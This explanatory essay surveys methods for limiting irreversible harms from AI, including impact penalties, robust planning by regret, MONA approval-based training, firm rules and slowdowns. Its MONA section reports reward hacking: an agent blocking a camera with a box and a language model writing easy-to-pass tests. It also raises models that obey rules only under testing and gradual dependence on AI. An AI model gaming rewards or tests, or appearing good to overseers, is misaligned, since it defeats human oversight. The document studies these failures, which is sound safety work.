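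Increasing something gradually and watching for harm can fail when the harm is delayed. Suppose a city raises the amount of a chemical in its water by one unit a month. Anything above 20 units is harmful, but the harm takes 12 months to appear. By the time anyone notices, the level has reached 32. To exceed the limit by no more than two units, the city would have to raise the level by only one unit every six months, and it would have to know about the delay in advance.

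Researchers have tried to measure directly whether an action closes off options. In 2020 Alexander Turner and colleagues described an AI that keeps track of how well it could achieve several unrelated test goals. For each action it pays a penalty equal to the average of

|ability to achieve a test goal after the action − ability after doing nothing|

One method penalizes an AI for actions that change its ability to achieve a set of test goals. Smashing a vase changes what the AI could do with the vase later, so it carries a penalty even if nobody told the AI that vases matter. In a simple video game, this method prevented many side effects while the AI still completed its tasks, even with a single random test goal. But the AI has to predict how an action will affect its future abilities, and it would receive no penalty for harming something that none of its test goals depends on.

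### Choosing plans that do tolerably in many futures

Planners who can't agree on the odds can look for a plan that does fairly well whatever happens. In 2003 Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND described a method for finding one. Planners use simple computer models to test each plan across thousands of possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails badly, and revise it.

One common way to compare plans is by regret, the difference between a plan's cost and the cost of the best plan for that future. Suppose a coastal town is considering these options, with costs in millions of dollars:

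| Plan | Sea rises a little | Sea rises moderately | Sea rises a lot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Low wall that engineers can raise later | 10 | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| High wall | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The low wall is never a bad choice, and the town can pick it without knowing how likely each future is. London's plan for the Thames Estuary uses a similar approach. Engineers monitor sea level and other signs, and can start larger works sooner if the water rises faster than expected.

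The method's result depends heavily on which futures the planners think of. Suppose they add one in which thousands of people move onto the flood plain because there is a wall, and then a storm breaks it. In that future, having no wall costs 20 million dollars and either wall costs 95 million. The largest regret for both walls becomes 75 million, so the town should now build nothing. The planners had to imagine this future, though they didn't need to give it a probability. Sometimes every plan leads to catastrophe in some future, and comparing regrets then gives little reassurance.

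### Approval in place of outcomes

An AI learns long, surprising strategies because training usually rewards an action for everything that follows from it. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which rewards each action for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer thinks it is. Later successes don't add to the reward, so training doesn't encourage the AI to prepare a trick that works ten steps later unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

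In one experiment, an AI was supposed to push a single box into a hole. It got a reward for each box that went in, and a camera ended the game when it detected one. With ordinary training, the AI learned to block the camera with one box and then push in the others. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA removed the incentive to do this.

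With MONA, the AI needs less foresight because the overseer supplies it. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that optimizes only for immediate results doesn't need a world model. But an overseer who can't foresee a harm may approve the action that causes it, and the AI can still learn to make each action look good to the overseer. An AI trained with MONA also misses strategies that work for reasons the overseer doesn't understand, and a company competing with less careful rivals might not accept the lost performance.

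### Firm rules

A rule such as "never help anyone build a biological weapon" lets an AI refuse without estimating how many people the weapon would kill. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic mostly explains the reasons for good behaviour and asks its Claude models to use judgment, but it keeps firm rules for some of the highest-stakes cases. It also asks Claude to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

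The firm rules restrict Claude's own actions and don't tell it to prevent others from doing the same things, so Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing. If a rule required Claude to minimise the number of biological weapons in the world, Claude would need to predict what every government and terrorist group might do, and it might find reasons to build one.

Rules work best when violations are easy to recognize. The constitution's firm rules apply only to flagrant cases, and unclear cases are left to judgment, which requires prediction. Someone could also split a forbidden project into 50 innocent-looking requests and send them to different AI systems. Nobody can write a specific rule against a danger nobody has thought of. Training may also fail, producing a model that follows its rules in tests but breaks them in an unfamiliar situation.

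### Slower development and stronger defences

Slowing AI development could give people time to improve the other methods. One company can't slow its competitors by waiting, although its example might make an agreement easier to reach.

A shared slowdown would help more, but it could lengthen the dangerous period. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in two years and predict the world well in ten. Halving the speed of all AI progress would double those times to four years and 20 years, so the dangerous period between them would last 16 years instead of eight. The slowdown would still be worthwhile if people used the extra time to build protections that don't depend on better AI, or if it mainly held back the dangerous abilities.

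Some protections work without anyone predicting the attack. If better ventilation and air filters cut the spread of airborne diseases by 55%, they would stop any airborne outbreak in which each case would otherwise infect fewer than about 2.2 people, even if nobody knew which disease was coming. But these measures alone wouldn't stop measles in a population without immunity, where each case infects several times that many people.

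Defensive research can also help attackers. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that an AI that finds software flaws is equally useful for fixing and exploiting them. Proving that software lacks certain flaws doesn't help attackers in this way. That is a good reason for ARIA's turn to cybersecurity, even if nobody ever builds a verifier for the whole world. But neither clean air nor secure software would protect people who willingly hand control to an AI.

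### Recognizing what can't be undone

Several of these approaches still depend on predicting which actions are irreversible. An AI that takes small steps has to stop before one it can't undo. An overseer needs to know when to withhold approval, and a company that slows down needs to know which release it couldn't recall.

Recognizing that an action may be permanent is usually easier than predicting everything it will do. Some warning signs are obvious, such as self-copying, killing, or the release of secret information. People can treat any action with one of these features as permanent without knowing its consequences, and demand much stronger evidence before allowing it. This rule will sometimes block harmless actions, but that is often acceptable.

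The warning signs are less useful when each step can be reversed but the whole series can't. Suppose a government lets AI systems take over a tenth of its work each year. In the first few years, it could switch the systems off and rehire the people who used to do the work. After ten years, many of those people have retired and nobody has trained replacements, so the government can no longer function without the AI, even though no single year's decision would have looked permanent.
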